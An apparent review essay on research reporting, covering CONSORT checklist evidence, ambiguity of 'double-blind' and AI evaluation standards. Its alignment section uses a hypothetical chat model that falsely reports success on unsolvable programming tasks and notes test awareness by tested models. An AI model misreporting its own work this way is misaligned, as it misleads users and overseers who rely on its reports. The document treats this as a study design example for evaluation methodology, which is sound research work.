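*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review mainly compared trials in journals that endorse CONSORT with trials in journals that do not, using 27 measures of completeness: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding, and a total score. Trials in endorsing journals were reported more completely on 25 of the 27. On five of these the difference was significant at the 1% level, a stricter test than usual, which the reviewers chose because the evaluations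 varied considerably and their validity was doubtful.

Some of the differences were large. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61, from 16 evaluations of 2,396 trials). If 25% of trials in other journals did so, about 45% in endorsing journals would. Trials in endorsing journals were also 1.61 times as likely to explain the sample size and 1.59 times as likely to describe how the investigators generated the random sequence. The two groups of trials did not differ in how well they described the treatments.

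It is much less clear that endorsement caused the difference. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse CONSORT may also have more editors, access to a statistician, and authors who already write better papers. Endorsement could also mean very little, since a journal counted as endorsing CONSORT if its instructions to authors recommended it. Turner and colleagues could not find out whether journals checked that authors had followed it. Three of the five reviewers disclosed that they had led the development of CONSORT. The evidence is weaker still for reporting guidelines more generally. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a review of nine guidelines by Stevens and colleagues, which was inconclusive about the effect of endorsement.

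In the accepted manuscript of the 2025 statement, Hopewell and colleagues also raised the possibility that authors have learned to satisfy more items on the list without making their reports more informative. The version in the BMJ does not include this doubt.

Trial reports have become more complete over time. In the largest measurement so far, *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score 21,041 open-access trial reports against the 2010 CONSORT checklist. On average, reports from before 1990 met 27% of the items, those from the 1990s 34%, and those from 2010 to 2024 57%. Some of that rise came before CONSORT could have had much influence, since it did not exist until 1996. Over the whole period, only 16% of reports described how the investigators concealed allocation, and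 2% gave the protocol's location.

These last figures may be too low. When Srinivasan and colleagues tested the model on 50 human-annotated reports, it was right 81% of the time, and most of its mistakes were failures to find something that had been reported. They then kept only its high-confidence judgements, which were right 92% of the time. The model was also given only the main article, although authors may publish details of their methods elsewhere. But human readers have found similar gaps. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) cites a sample of 616 trials from December 2006, ten years after the first CONSORT statement, in which 75% of reports did not mention the method of concealment and 47% did not define the primary outcome.

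### Requests to authors and reviewers

Researchers have tested whether a journal can improve papers by using a checklist, randomly assigning manuscripts to the checklist or the usual process. The largest of these experiments concerned animal research, where the counterpart of CONSORT is ARRIVE, a guideline first published in 2010. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (IICARus), Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE. For half of them, the journal requested a completed ARRIVE checklist showing the page where each item was addressed. The other half went through the usual process. The journal accepted 672 papers (the abstract gives 762, but the groups of 340 and 332 add up to 672). Trained assessors who did not know which group each paper was in then scored it on 38 subitems.

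No paper in either group met all of them. That was the trial's primary outcome, and it was a poor choice, because papers could have improved a great deal without meeting every one. Results for the individual subitems are more informative, but they also show little benefit. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant subitems with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Only one subitem improved significantly. In the checklist group, 74% of papers described the animals' living conditions, such as food, temperature and lighting, compared with 52% in the control group. Blinded assessment of the outcome matters more for judging bias, and 19% of papers in each group reported on it. More papers reported on random assignment with the checklist (42% against 29%), but this comparison was exploratory and had no significance test. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect rises of about 20 percentage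 points in a single subitem, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. In 31 of the 332 cases, the authors never sent a checklist, and their papers went ahead anyway. Checklist entries can also be wrong. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* surveyed 250 published animal studies from 2018. Of these, 18 claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none came close. Three papers included a completed checklist, and some entries did not match the paper. For example, the animals' health was marked "not relevant".

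The WebCONSORT experiment tested whether a more convenient checklist would improve authors' reporting. Forty-six medical journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist directed authors to a website while they were revising their papers. Half the authors got a list of items tailored to their type of trial, including the relevant extensions. The other half, the control group, got only a tool for drawing the flow diagram. Assessors then looked for the ten main CONSORT items that experts considered most important and most often badly reported, plus five for each extension. Papers in the WebCONSORT group reported 51% of these items and papers in the control group 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 10). Hopewell and colleagues had hoped for a difference of 15 points, which is outside that interval.

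The flow diagram of this trial shows that the researchers randomised 324 manuscripts but analysed only 197, mainly because many of the others did not report randomised trials. In their commentary, *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* (2016), Cobo and González pointed out that editorial staff had selected these manuscripts despite clear instructions. In more than a fifth of the papers analysed, authors had also picked the wrong extension or missed one they needed, which limits how much a checklist can help them.

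Reminding peer reviewers to check for important reporting items did not clearly improve published papers in two trials by Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. In both trials, the journal emailed reviewers a list of ten items with short explanations and asked them to check each one and request whatever was missing. The first trial randomised 510 manuscripts reporting trial results at seven journals, and 243 were published. The published papers adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to 8.0). The second trial covered 178 published protocols and used items from SPIRIT, CONSORT's sister guideline for trial protocols. These protocols adequately reported 46.1% of the items with the reminder and 45.6% without it.

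Neither trial rules out a small benefit, and emailing a reminder takes almost no effort. But a reminder that adds at most 8 points would leave most of the reporting gaps unfilled.

### When somebody checks the paper

A much smaller experiment had a better result. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (2020), Blanco, Schroter and colleagues randomised 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, which already required a CONSORT checklist. For half of them, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well used the authors' checklist to find the passage for each of eight core items and checked whether the information was there. He then wrote specific requests, with examples of good reporting, which the editor sent to the authors with the peer reviews. In one sample request, he asked the authors to state who was blinded, and "not just state that it was a double-blind randomised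 trial".

After revision, the papers he had checked adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The difference was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58) after adjusting for how complete the papers were at the start. That is about 18 percentage points, compared with 4 for WebCONSORT and 2.7 for the reminders to reviewers of trial results, though the three experiments scored different sets of items. The benefit was clearest in the descriptions of outcomes, allocation concealment, blinding and numerical results, which a reviewer needs to assess risk of bias.

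This is thin evidence, since it comes from 24 manuscripts, one journal and one checker. The journal also rejected six of the papers after the first round of review, so they were never revised, and Blanco and colleagues had to assume their final scores. Leaving those six out raises the difference to 1.75 items. In the worst case the difference falls to 0.03, but this assumes that the three rejected control papers would have reached full marks and the three in the other group would not have changed. That is very unlikely, because only three of the nine revised control papers improved, and none of those three reached full marks.

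All 24 papers had been submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist, yet before the intervention they adequately reported, on average, fewer than five of the eight items. Completing the checklist evidently did not lead authors to supply the information. In IICARus, authors vouched for their own papers, WebCONSORT gave authors a tidier checklist, and the reminders relied on busy reviewers to check the papers. At *BMJ Open*, someone other than the authors compared the paper with the checklist, and the authors received a precise request while an editor was still deciding whether to publish. I would put most weight on that combination, although the experiment did not test its parts separately.

 

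Other evidence only partly fits this explanation. Hair and colleagues report that reporting improved at ten Nature journals, relative to similar journals, after they made a checklist compulsory at the first revision, but the comparison was not randomised. Blanco and colleagues also mention an earlier randomised trial in which a statistician gave papers an additional review against reporting guidelines. The benefit was small, and less than the researchers had expected, so an expert check does not guarantee a large improvement.

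Helping authors earlier, while they are still writing, has had mixed results. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, had master's and doctoral students write methods sections from the protocols of real trials. Sections written with a tool that supported the use of CONSORT scored 2.1 points higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 10, than sections written without it. However, the students were doing an exercise rather than writing their own papers. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested templates with the guideline items built in and did not find reliable evidence that they improved reporting.

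Checking every paper would take a lot of time. The student at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript, checking only eight items from a much longer list. At that rate, a journal that sends 1,000 trial reports a year to reviewers would need 1,450 hours of skilled work. A language model could do a first pass far more cheaply, and Srinivasan and colleagues propose using models for large-scale audits. But their model checked only whether information was present, not whether it was accurate or adequate. Models may also disagree with each other. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) examined this in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* by giving three models the same 20 trials. Human assessors disagree on some items too. In IICARus, kappa was 0.90 for whether the title named the species, but −0.03 for whether the paper specified the unit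 of analysis, such as a single animal or a whole cage. A journal that wants to enforce a checklist would do well to start with items its checkers can agree on.

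## Why does "double-blind" not tell a reader who was blinded?

Under CONSORT, authors should state who did not know the treatment assignments, but many write only "double-blind". Suppose a radiologist scores X-rays of patients' hands in a trial of an arthritis drug. A reviewer using RoB 2 has to find out whether the radiologist knew who got the drug. A reviewer who thinks "double-blind" refers to patients and doctors learns nothing about the radiologist from the word, while one who thinks it refers to patients and outcome assessors will probably rate the measurement of the X-ray result at low risk of bias.

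### What readers and authors think the term means

Doctors disagree widely about what "double-blind" means, as Devereaux, Manns and colleagues (2001) found in *Physician Interpretations and Textbook Definitions of Blinding Terminology in Randomized Controlled Trials*. In 1999 they asked 91 internal medicine physicians at three Canadian university hospitals which groups are blinded in single-, double- and triple-blind trials. The physicians could choose participants, health care providers, data collectors, outcome assessors, data analysts and the people who write the article. The researchers also checked the definitions in 25 textbooks.

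| Term | Interpretations among physicians | Physicians who chose the commonest | Definitions in textbooks | Textbooks with the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-blind | 10 | 75% | 5 | 74% |
| Double-blind | 17 | 38% | 9 | 43% |
| Triple-blind | 15 | 18% | 7 | 14% |

Agreement falls as the terms imply more blinding. If each physician gave one interpretation, two picked at random would have agreed on what "double-blind" means between about 16% and 30% of the time, depending on how the less common interpretations were distributed. Looking the term up would not have helped much, since the textbooks disagreed nearly as often.

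Even people who run trials disagree about what "double-blind" means. For *Who is blinded in randomized clinical trials?*, Haahr and Hróbjartsson (2006) examined 200 trials and surveyed their authors, 130 of whom replied. According to the review *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, the authors gave 15 different meanings of "double-blind" and typically believed that their own was the most widely used. That belief helps explain why the problem persists, because an author who thinks everyone shares a definition has no reason to spell it out.

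A later survey, *Definitions of blinding in randomised controlled trials of interventions* (Penić, Begić and colleagues, 2020), found the same disagreement among anaesthesiology trial authors. Only 40 of the 231 authors contacted replied, which is too few to estimate how common each definition is but enough to show that trial authors still differed.

### What authors report

Trials called double-blind also differ in whom they blind. *In the dark* (Montori, Bhandari and colleagues, 2002) examined 40 consecutive trials from each of five leading journals. Authors described 83 of the 200 trials as double-blind, and these 83 had eight different combinations of blinded groups. *Who knew?* (Lang and Stroup, 2020) notes that 41 of the 83 trial reports did not identify any blinded group. For each group, such as participants or analysts, fewer than a quarter of all 200 reports gave its blinding status.

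This ambiguity also affects research on whether blinding matters. *The Landscape and Lexicon of Blinding in Randomized Trials* (Schulz, Chalmers and Altman, 2002) cites a review in which trials that were not double-blind exaggerated the effects of treatment by about 19% on average. If "double-blind" covers several combinations of people, this average cannot show whether the exaggeration came mostly from patients, assessors or others knowing which treatment was given.

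Reporting was still poor more than a decade after Montori's study. Penić and colleagues examined 622 trials published in seven anaesthesiology journals from 2014 to 2016, and found only one whose authors fully reported the blinding status of the people involved. "Double-blind" was the most common description. Hopewell and colleagues cite a less demanding measure from the same review: authors stated whether participants, care providers and data collectors were blinded in 14% of the trials. That share rose from 10% to 26% over the three years.

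A trial's entry in a public registry often differs from the publication on who was blinded, so checking it may not fill the gaps. Lang and Stroup report that in 88 of 126 registered anaesthesiology trials (70%), the groups described as blind in the publication were not the groups listed in the protocol. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Discordant Information on Blinding in Trial Registries and Published Research*, compared publications with registry entries for 1,340 trials, most of them industry-funded, and found at least one inconsistency in 80.6%. In a separate random sample of 98 trials, they found inconsistencies in 71.4%.

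The 80.6% includes trials in which the two sources contradict each other, but Zhang and colleagues also counted a trial as inconsistent if the registry entry gave only part of the information, or if neither source gave any. When participants, clinicians and outcome assessors were considered separately, the share was between 36% and 40% for each group. Some of these cases may be changes of plan or hasty registry entries. But if the registry lists a blind assessor and the paper does not, a reader can't tell which is right.

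### When a paper is silent

A trial may have been blinded even if its report does not mention it. *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment* (2004) covers 105 trial reports. Researchers noted which safeguards the reports left out, then asked the trialists what they had done, and got answers for 98 trials.

| Safeguard | Reports that did not mention it either way | Of these, trials whose authors said they had used it |
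|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 55% | 96% |
| Blinding of participants | 26% | 20% |
| Blinding of health care providers | 64% | 65% |
| Blinding of data collectors | 84% | 65% |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 83% | 79% |
| Blinding of data analysts | 96% | 50% |

About 81 of the 98 reports didn't state whether the outcome assessors were blind, but the authors said they were in about 64 of those trials. A reader who treated every omission as a failure to blind would have been wrong about most of them. Only about 25 reports omitted whether participants were blind, and participants were blind in about five of those trials, perhaps because authors who make a convincing placebo seldom forget to mention it. When a report didn't state whether the data analysts were blind, they were about as likely to be blind as not.

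The right-hand column relies on the authors' own accounts, which may be flattering. The 96% for allocation concealment in particular may be too high. The researchers concluded that readers should not assume unreported safeguards were absent. That is sensible, but it doesn't justify assuming they were present either, especially in a field where nobody has asked authors which safeguards they used.

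### Define the term or drop it

Researchers have proposed two remedies. Miller and Stewart (2011), in *The blind leading the blind*, recommend keeping the terms single-, double- and triple-blind and giving each a standard definition. Authors could keep using short, familiar terms, and readers would have to learn each definition only once. Lang and Stroup would drop these adjectives, describe a trial only as blinded or unblinded, and include a table showing who was unaware of which information.

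Their main argument against a fixed definition is that too many people can be blind. They list eleven groups:

- the participants themselves
- doctors, nurses and others who provide care
- pharmacists
- laboratory staff
- people who collect and manage the data
- outcome assessors, who record how participants fared
- adjudicators, who check whether an outcome meets the trial's definition
- statisticians
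- the trial's managers
- the committee that monitors data and safety
- the people who write the paper

If "double-blind" means that two of the eleven groups were blinded, it could refer to any of 55 pairs (11 × 10 / 2). Even the five groups that researchers most often recommend blinding make 10 pairs. Many of the physicians in the 2001 survey thought that the term covered more than two groups. If it can mean any combination of two or more, there are 2,036 possibilities.

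If "double-blind" officially meant that participants and outcome assessors were blinded, there would be no term for a trial that blinded participants and care providers. Miller and Stewart could fairly reply that investigators never use most of the 55 pairs, and that definitions for the few common ones would cover most trials. A standard definition could therefore still be useful, even though one word cannot describe every trial.

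In practice, it is also hard to get people to agree on the definition. Schulz and colleagues use "double-blind" for trials in which three groups are unaware: participants, investigators and outcome assessors. They explain that in medicine the investigator and the assessor are often the same person, but concede that the term is sometimes misleading. They also use "investigators" for a broad team, including the people who design the trial, enrol patients, provide care and collect routine data, so a reader who knows their definition still has to ask which of these people were unaware. Even an agreed definition would leave older papers ambiguous, because it can't change what the term meant in them.

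As a compromise between the two remedies, Schulz and colleagues would let authors use "double-blind" if they define it and state what they did to keep each group unaware. That would solve the problem if authors complied. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, the 2010 version of CONSORT went further and told authors to abandon "double-blind" and similar terms. Yet "double-blind" was still the most common description in the anaesthesiology trials of 2014 to 2016. Neither a definition nor a ban does much good if authors ignore it and editors let them.

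Even with agreed definitions, the terms "single-blind", "double-blind" and "triple-blind" would wrongly suggest that more blinding means a better trial. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to trial protocols, notes that blinding the data monitoring committee is generally discouraged. This committee watches for signs that a treatment is harming people, which is hard to do without knowing who received it. A double-blind trial can also be badly randomised.

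### The "Who Knew" table

Lang and Stroup's table has four columns: the group, the information withheld from it, how the investigators withheld it, and whether the blinding was compromised. Authors must fill in a row for each of six groups: the person who assigns participants, the participants, care providers, data collectors and managers, outcome assessors, and statisticians. They add rows for any other group that was blinded. If one person had two jobs, such as caring for patients and collecting data, they put both in the same row. If the blinding was compromised, they discuss in the text how this might affect the results.

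The second column matters because people can be unaware of different things. In Lang and Stroup's sample table, the investigators do not tell the outcome assessors the purpose of the study, the group assignments, or the participants' characteristics. A pathologist who does not know which drug a patient received may still guess what the researchers hope to find, and may read an ambiguous slide to match.

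The table's first row, on the person who assigns participants, describes allocation concealment rather than blinding, even though Lang and Stroup themselves complain that readers confuse the two. "Blinded" on its own is also vaguer than "double-blind", so a reader who sees only the title or abstract would know less than before. Fifteen editors, epidemiologists and other researchers co-signed the proposal, but Lang and Stroup did not test whether authors would fill in the table correctly or whether readers would judge trials better with it. An editor would have to check the entries, because authors often submit CONSORT checklists for papers that lack the listed information.

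Still, the table is the better remedy for someone appraising a study. An editor can easily spot an empty cell, and someone can challenge a wrong entry because it is a specific claim. An author who writes only "double-blind" can leave out the same information without anyone noticing.

### The table applied to an alignment experiment

The table needs some changes for alignment research. In the earlier hypothetical example, a team penalised a chat model for false reports of success, then compared it with an unpenalised copy on 500 unsolvable programming tasks. Six roles matter in this study, and the tested model fills one of them.

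| Role | Information withheld | How the team withheld it | Compromised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method designer | The test tasks | The test author kept them in a folder that the designer could not open | Yes: the designer saw 20 of them at a planning meeting |
| Trainer, who carried out both training runs | The test tasks, and all test scores until training ended | Same folder, and nobody ran the test before the final versions were ready | No |
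| Test author | How the penalty works | The author worked from a one-page description of the behaviour | No |
| Judge (a second model) | Which model wrote each answer | The team removed the names and shuffled the answers | Yes: the trained model often opens with the same stock phrase |
| Analyst | Which results belong to which model | The team labelled the models A and B until the analysis code was final | No |
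| Tested model | That the tasks are a test | The test author imitated ordinary users' requests | Not known: nobody checked |

In a drug trial, the information withheld is usually the treatment assignment. In an alignment study, it depends on the role. The designer and trainer must not see the test, the judge and analyst must not know which model is which, and the tested model should have no sign that it is being tested. "Blind" is therefore even less informative than in medicine, because a reader has to ask both who was blinded and what was withheld from them.

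Listing the breaches in the table lets a reader estimate how serious they are. In the earlier example, the comparison model made false reports on 150 of the 500 tasks and the trained model on 50, a difference of 20 percentage points. In the worst case, the comparison model made false reports on all 20 tasks that the designer saw and the trained model on none. Excluding those tasks leaves 130 and 50 false reports out of 480, which is still a difference of about 17 points. Those 20 tasks alone therefore cannot explain the result, although the breach could still have affected it if the designer adjusted the method to suit other tasks of the same kind.

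The stock phrase is more worrying because it could affect the judge's marks on any answer that contains it. Doctors have a similar problem when a drug's side effects reveal who is taking it. Schulz and colleagues describe one solution, the active placebo, which imitates side effects such as a dry mouth. The alignment team could similarly have another program rewrite both models' answers in the same style before the judge reads them, as long as somebody checks that their meaning hasn't changed.

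The team might also want to know whether the judge can tell the models apart. Schulz and colleagues suggest asking blinded people to guess the treatment, since they should do no better than chance if the blinding worked, though they note the answers are hard to interpret. Lang and Stroup think such a test is uninformative after a trial, because the guesses depend partly on how well people expected the treatment to work. A patient who recovers may guess that she had the drug, even if nothing else revealed it.

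The same difficulty arises with the chat models. If the training worked, the trained model gives honest answers more often, and a judge could identify it from the honesty alone. The team can separate other clues from the outcome more easily than a doctor can, by using programming tasks that both models solve and report truthfully. If the judge correctly identifies the trained model in 140 of 200 pairs of such answers, something other than honesty is revealing it, since chance would usually produce between 86 and 114 correct guesses.

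Small teams will often have to combine rows. If the method's designer also wrote the test, the row would be labelled "method designer and test author", with "none" entered for information withheld. The result could still be correct, but readers would have a reason to want a test written by someone else.

### "Held-out", "independent" and "blind"

Without the table, the team might describe its experiment in one sentence: "An independent, blind judge scored the model's answers on held-out tasks." That sentence could be true, but "independent," "blind" and "held-out" would each leave an important question open.

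Developers can call tasks "held-out" in several different situations. The team may have written 1,000 tasks from one template, trained on half and tested on the rest, so the test tasks are near copies of the training tasks. Or the tasks may be absent from the extra training but present in the much larger body of text the starting model first learned from.

The tasks may also be new to the model but familiar to the people developing it. Suppose the team trains ten versions, tests each on the same 500 held-out tasks, and publishes the result for the version with the lowest false-report rate. If all ten have a true rate of 10% and their measured rates vary independently, the lowest measured rate will be about 8% on average. The published figure is then about 2 points too low, even though no version was trained on the test tasks, because the team used the test to choose among them. A reader therefore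 needs to know what the tasks were held out from and how many times anyone looked at the scores before the team chose the final version.

The word "independent" leaves unclear whom the judge is independent of. The judge could be a model from another company, a different model from the same company, or a fresh copy of the starting model with new instructions. A fresh copy may well share the tested model's mistakes, such as accepting the same false claim that a program works. Human judges may work for another organisation but depend on the developer for payment, access or permission to publish. Independence is also separate from blinding, since an outside judge can know which answers came from the new model, and a team member can score answers without knowing.

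"Blind" most naturally suggests that the judge did not know which model wrote each answer. But it might mean only that the judge did not see the other judges' scores, or did not know the hypothesis. A reader also cannot tell from the word that a stock phrase identified the trained model.

The team could answer most of these questions in two sentences: "A model from another company scored the answers without being told which model wrote them, although a recurring phrase may have revealed it. The test author wrote the 500 tasks separately from the training tasks, and we ran the test once, after training ended."

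## Which reporting standards exist for AI evaluations, and have checklists worked there?

AI has no single equivalent of CONSORT, but since 2020 researchers and government bodies have published several standards for reporting evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A claim that an alignment method works depends on both an evaluation and a comparison model, and few of the standards cover the comparison.

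### Trials with human participants

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends CONSORT to clinical trials of AI products, such as a program that helps radiologists find tumours. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it adds 14 items, including ones on the version of the algorithm and how people worked with it. The version matters because a software update halfway through a trial gives later patients a different treatment. A reader can use CONSORT-AI to check the report of a trial that tests whether radiologists miss fewer tumours with the program, but it was not designed for experiments in which the subjects are models rather than patients.

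*Principles and Guidelines* itself contains 33 guidelines for randomised trials, in any field, that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. Such trials are sometimes called human uplift studies. Researchers might randomly assign 200 students to plan a laboratory procedure with or without a chat model, then compare the plans. The guidelines rest on five principles, four of them from a 2002 framework by Shadish, Cook and Campbell:

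- Construct validity: whether the outcome measure captures what the researchers want to know about.
- Internal validity: whether access to the AI system caused the difference.
- External validity: which other people, tasks and settings the result applies to.
- Statistical conclusion validity: whether the numbers are strong enough to support the conclusion.

The fifth is transparency, so that others can see what the researchers did and repeat the analysis.

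AI trials have some problems that drug trials rarely have. Students in the control group may use a chatbot at home, and a developer may update the model during the study. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version and monitoring what participants use. They also set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. A trial then needs about 70% more participants to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

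Researchers should also state the population, task, organisational context and AI system to which their findings apply, and what evidence they would need to support broader claims. An appendix suggests wording for each principle. An invented claim that follows this advice might read: "Among biology students with no laboratory experience, four hours of access to this version of the model raised the share with a workable plan from 20% to 35%. We did not test experts, other tasks or later versions."

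An alignment team could use the same form: "In one training run from this starting model, the penalty cut false reports of success on 500 unsolvable programming tasks from 30% to 10%. We did not test other starting models or ordinary use." A reader learns from these two sentences that the result comes from a single training run. Much of the other advice would be harder to transfer because it concerns human participants, who drop out, talk to each other and use chatbots they were supposed to avoid.

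### Reports on a single model

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a model report, also called a system card, which includes results of safety tests. STREAM is a standard for how these reports cover benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

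Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat the test is relevant to and what score, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out. The report should include a sample question, the number of questions and the scoring method. If a second model graded the answers, the developer describes it and states whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other models. The developer also reports the exact model version tested, how the testers got it to perform well, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score, and how people did on the same test.

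The last part of the checklist covers interpretation, and some of its items have no obvious counterpart in CONSORT. Developers state what evidence would have disproved their conclusions, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. These items suit an industry where several teams may be testing a model shortly before its launch.

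Developers also report which safeguards were active during testing. Suppose a model answers 70% of virology questions correctly without safeguards and 15% with them, because it refuses most of the rest. A report that gives only the 15% understates how much the model could help someone who gets past the safeguards. Comparing the two figures is a small alignment experiment, since it shows what the safeguards changed.

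STREAM also has an entry for results from ablations (tests repeated with some component removed) or other alternative conditions. A developer could use it to report how the model behaved without a particular alignment method. But a test with a different prompt might also satisfy the entry, and the checklist has no entries on how a comparison model was trained or whether the judge could tell the two models apart.

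Like CONSORT, STREAM is a reporting standard, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it does not address the quality of the evaluations themselves. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out details that would help someone build a weapon, provided that an independent body sees them and the report includes a statement from that body. An alignment team could do the same with test tasks it wants to keep out of future training data.

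In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to report who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They also ask evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Even if two evaluators run the same test competently, finding no problem after a week with the unprotected model means something different from finding none after an afternoon with the public version. Audit Cards also cover payment and conflicts of interest, which RoB 2's developers left out of their domains.

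### Benchmarks and their scores

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and provides a checklist for designing better ones. Of the 210, 81% test only for known risks, for example with a fixed list of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. In 79%, the main or only measure is a simple proportion, such as the share of harmful answers, and 68% rely on single exchanges with the model. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

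The checklist draws on ten recommendations. Designers should document what their benchmark misses, explain how its scores relate to real-world harm, quantify uncertainty, and record the exact versions of the model, the judge and the prompts. They should also base test prompts on real conversations where possible. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm. An alignment team that reports a halved score likewise cannot assume that harm has halved.

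They apply the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The benchmark does well on the source of its definitions, and its model judge agreed closely with human reviewers (kappa 0.86). But it reports refusal rates, such as 89%, without confidence intervals, and language models wrote most of the prompts, with human review. Its main measure, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, is also limited as evidence for alignment claims, because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

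Evaluation Cards are mainly for readers of published scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined results from leaderboards, developers and independent evaluators in one public database. For each score, a reader can see whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the result, and whether other reports of the same score used a different setup. The cards give no grades and have no pass mark.

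The framework behind the cards is based on 52 papers on evaluation practice and covers more than the cards display, including a group of items on "contamination, gaming & awareness". Reuel and colleagues limit the cards to what published material is likely to contain, and leave decisions made before a test, such as a commitment to a protocol, to preregistration. This makes the cards easier to fill in, but a reader who suspects that a team chose its test after seeing the results will need another source.

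### What governments ask for

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU.

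For a claim about an alignment method, internal validity would mean that the method caused the change in behaviour. But the code's requirement applies to evaluations of models, so a developer could presumably satisfy it with sound tests of the finished model, without training a comparison model.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft's practices are voluntary and cover automated benchmark evaluations. The practices follow the order of an evaluation: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, then analysing and reporting the results. For validity, the draft recommends that evaluators choose benchmarks that fit their objective, make comparisons between models meaningful, test under realistic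 conditions, and qualify their claims. The network's guidance, dated July 2026, still refers to the draft.

NIST has also published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark scores. In it, NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with a method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A third document, the draft AI 200-2, is a more general guide for organisations designing their own assessments. NIST invited comments on the draft until 6 October (*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026).

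AI 800-2 focuses on capabilities, although NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this focus leaves out too much about reliability. Suppose two AI systems each complete 70 of 100 tasks, but one fails on the same 30 tasks every time and the other fails on a different 30 in each run. A user can learn to avoid the first system's failures but not the second's, even though their scores are the same. The Princeton researchers therefore recommend repeated runs, and used five per task in their study of 14 models.

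The same applies to the chat model that falsely reports success on 10% of its programming tasks. It might make a false report on the same 50 tasks every time, or on each of the 500 tasks about one time in ten. The team can't tell which from a single run. If it is the same 50 tasks, the team should look for something they have in common, but that would waste time if the false reports are spread across all 500.

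The network's *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and includes two useful rules for alignment teams. Evaluators should score every model's answers with the same criteria and grader, even if they prompt the models differently. They should also check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

However, the guidance does not cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Alignment methods are mainly meant to change propensities. The chat model in the example could presumably always admit failure, and the training made it do so more often. The guidance also excludes adversarial tests of safeguards and tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. It therefore leaves out most of the tests that alignment researchers use, though the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science may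 address these areas in future publications.

Canada's department for innovation and industry, ISED, has published broader advice that also applies to tests of alignment and safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends reporting how much people checked automated judges' work. These disclosures would improve many alignment papers, but they are general enough that an author could satisfy them without mentioning how the comparison model was trained.

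### Standards for one score, claims about two models

The table shows how far each standard covers a comparison between a model with an alignment method and one without it.

| Standard | What it covers | Does it cover the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials of AI products | No, it covers comparisons between groups of people |
| 33 guidelines | Randomised trials of AI's effect on people | No, for the same reason |
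| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports | Partly, through entries on safeguards and ablations |
| Audit Cards | The circumstances of an evaluation | No, but they cover who ran the test |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark scores | No, they compare reports of the same model's score |
| Safety-benchmark checklist | The design of safety tests | No, it covers only the test |
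| EU code, Appendix 3 | Evaluations of general-purpose models | Not specifically |
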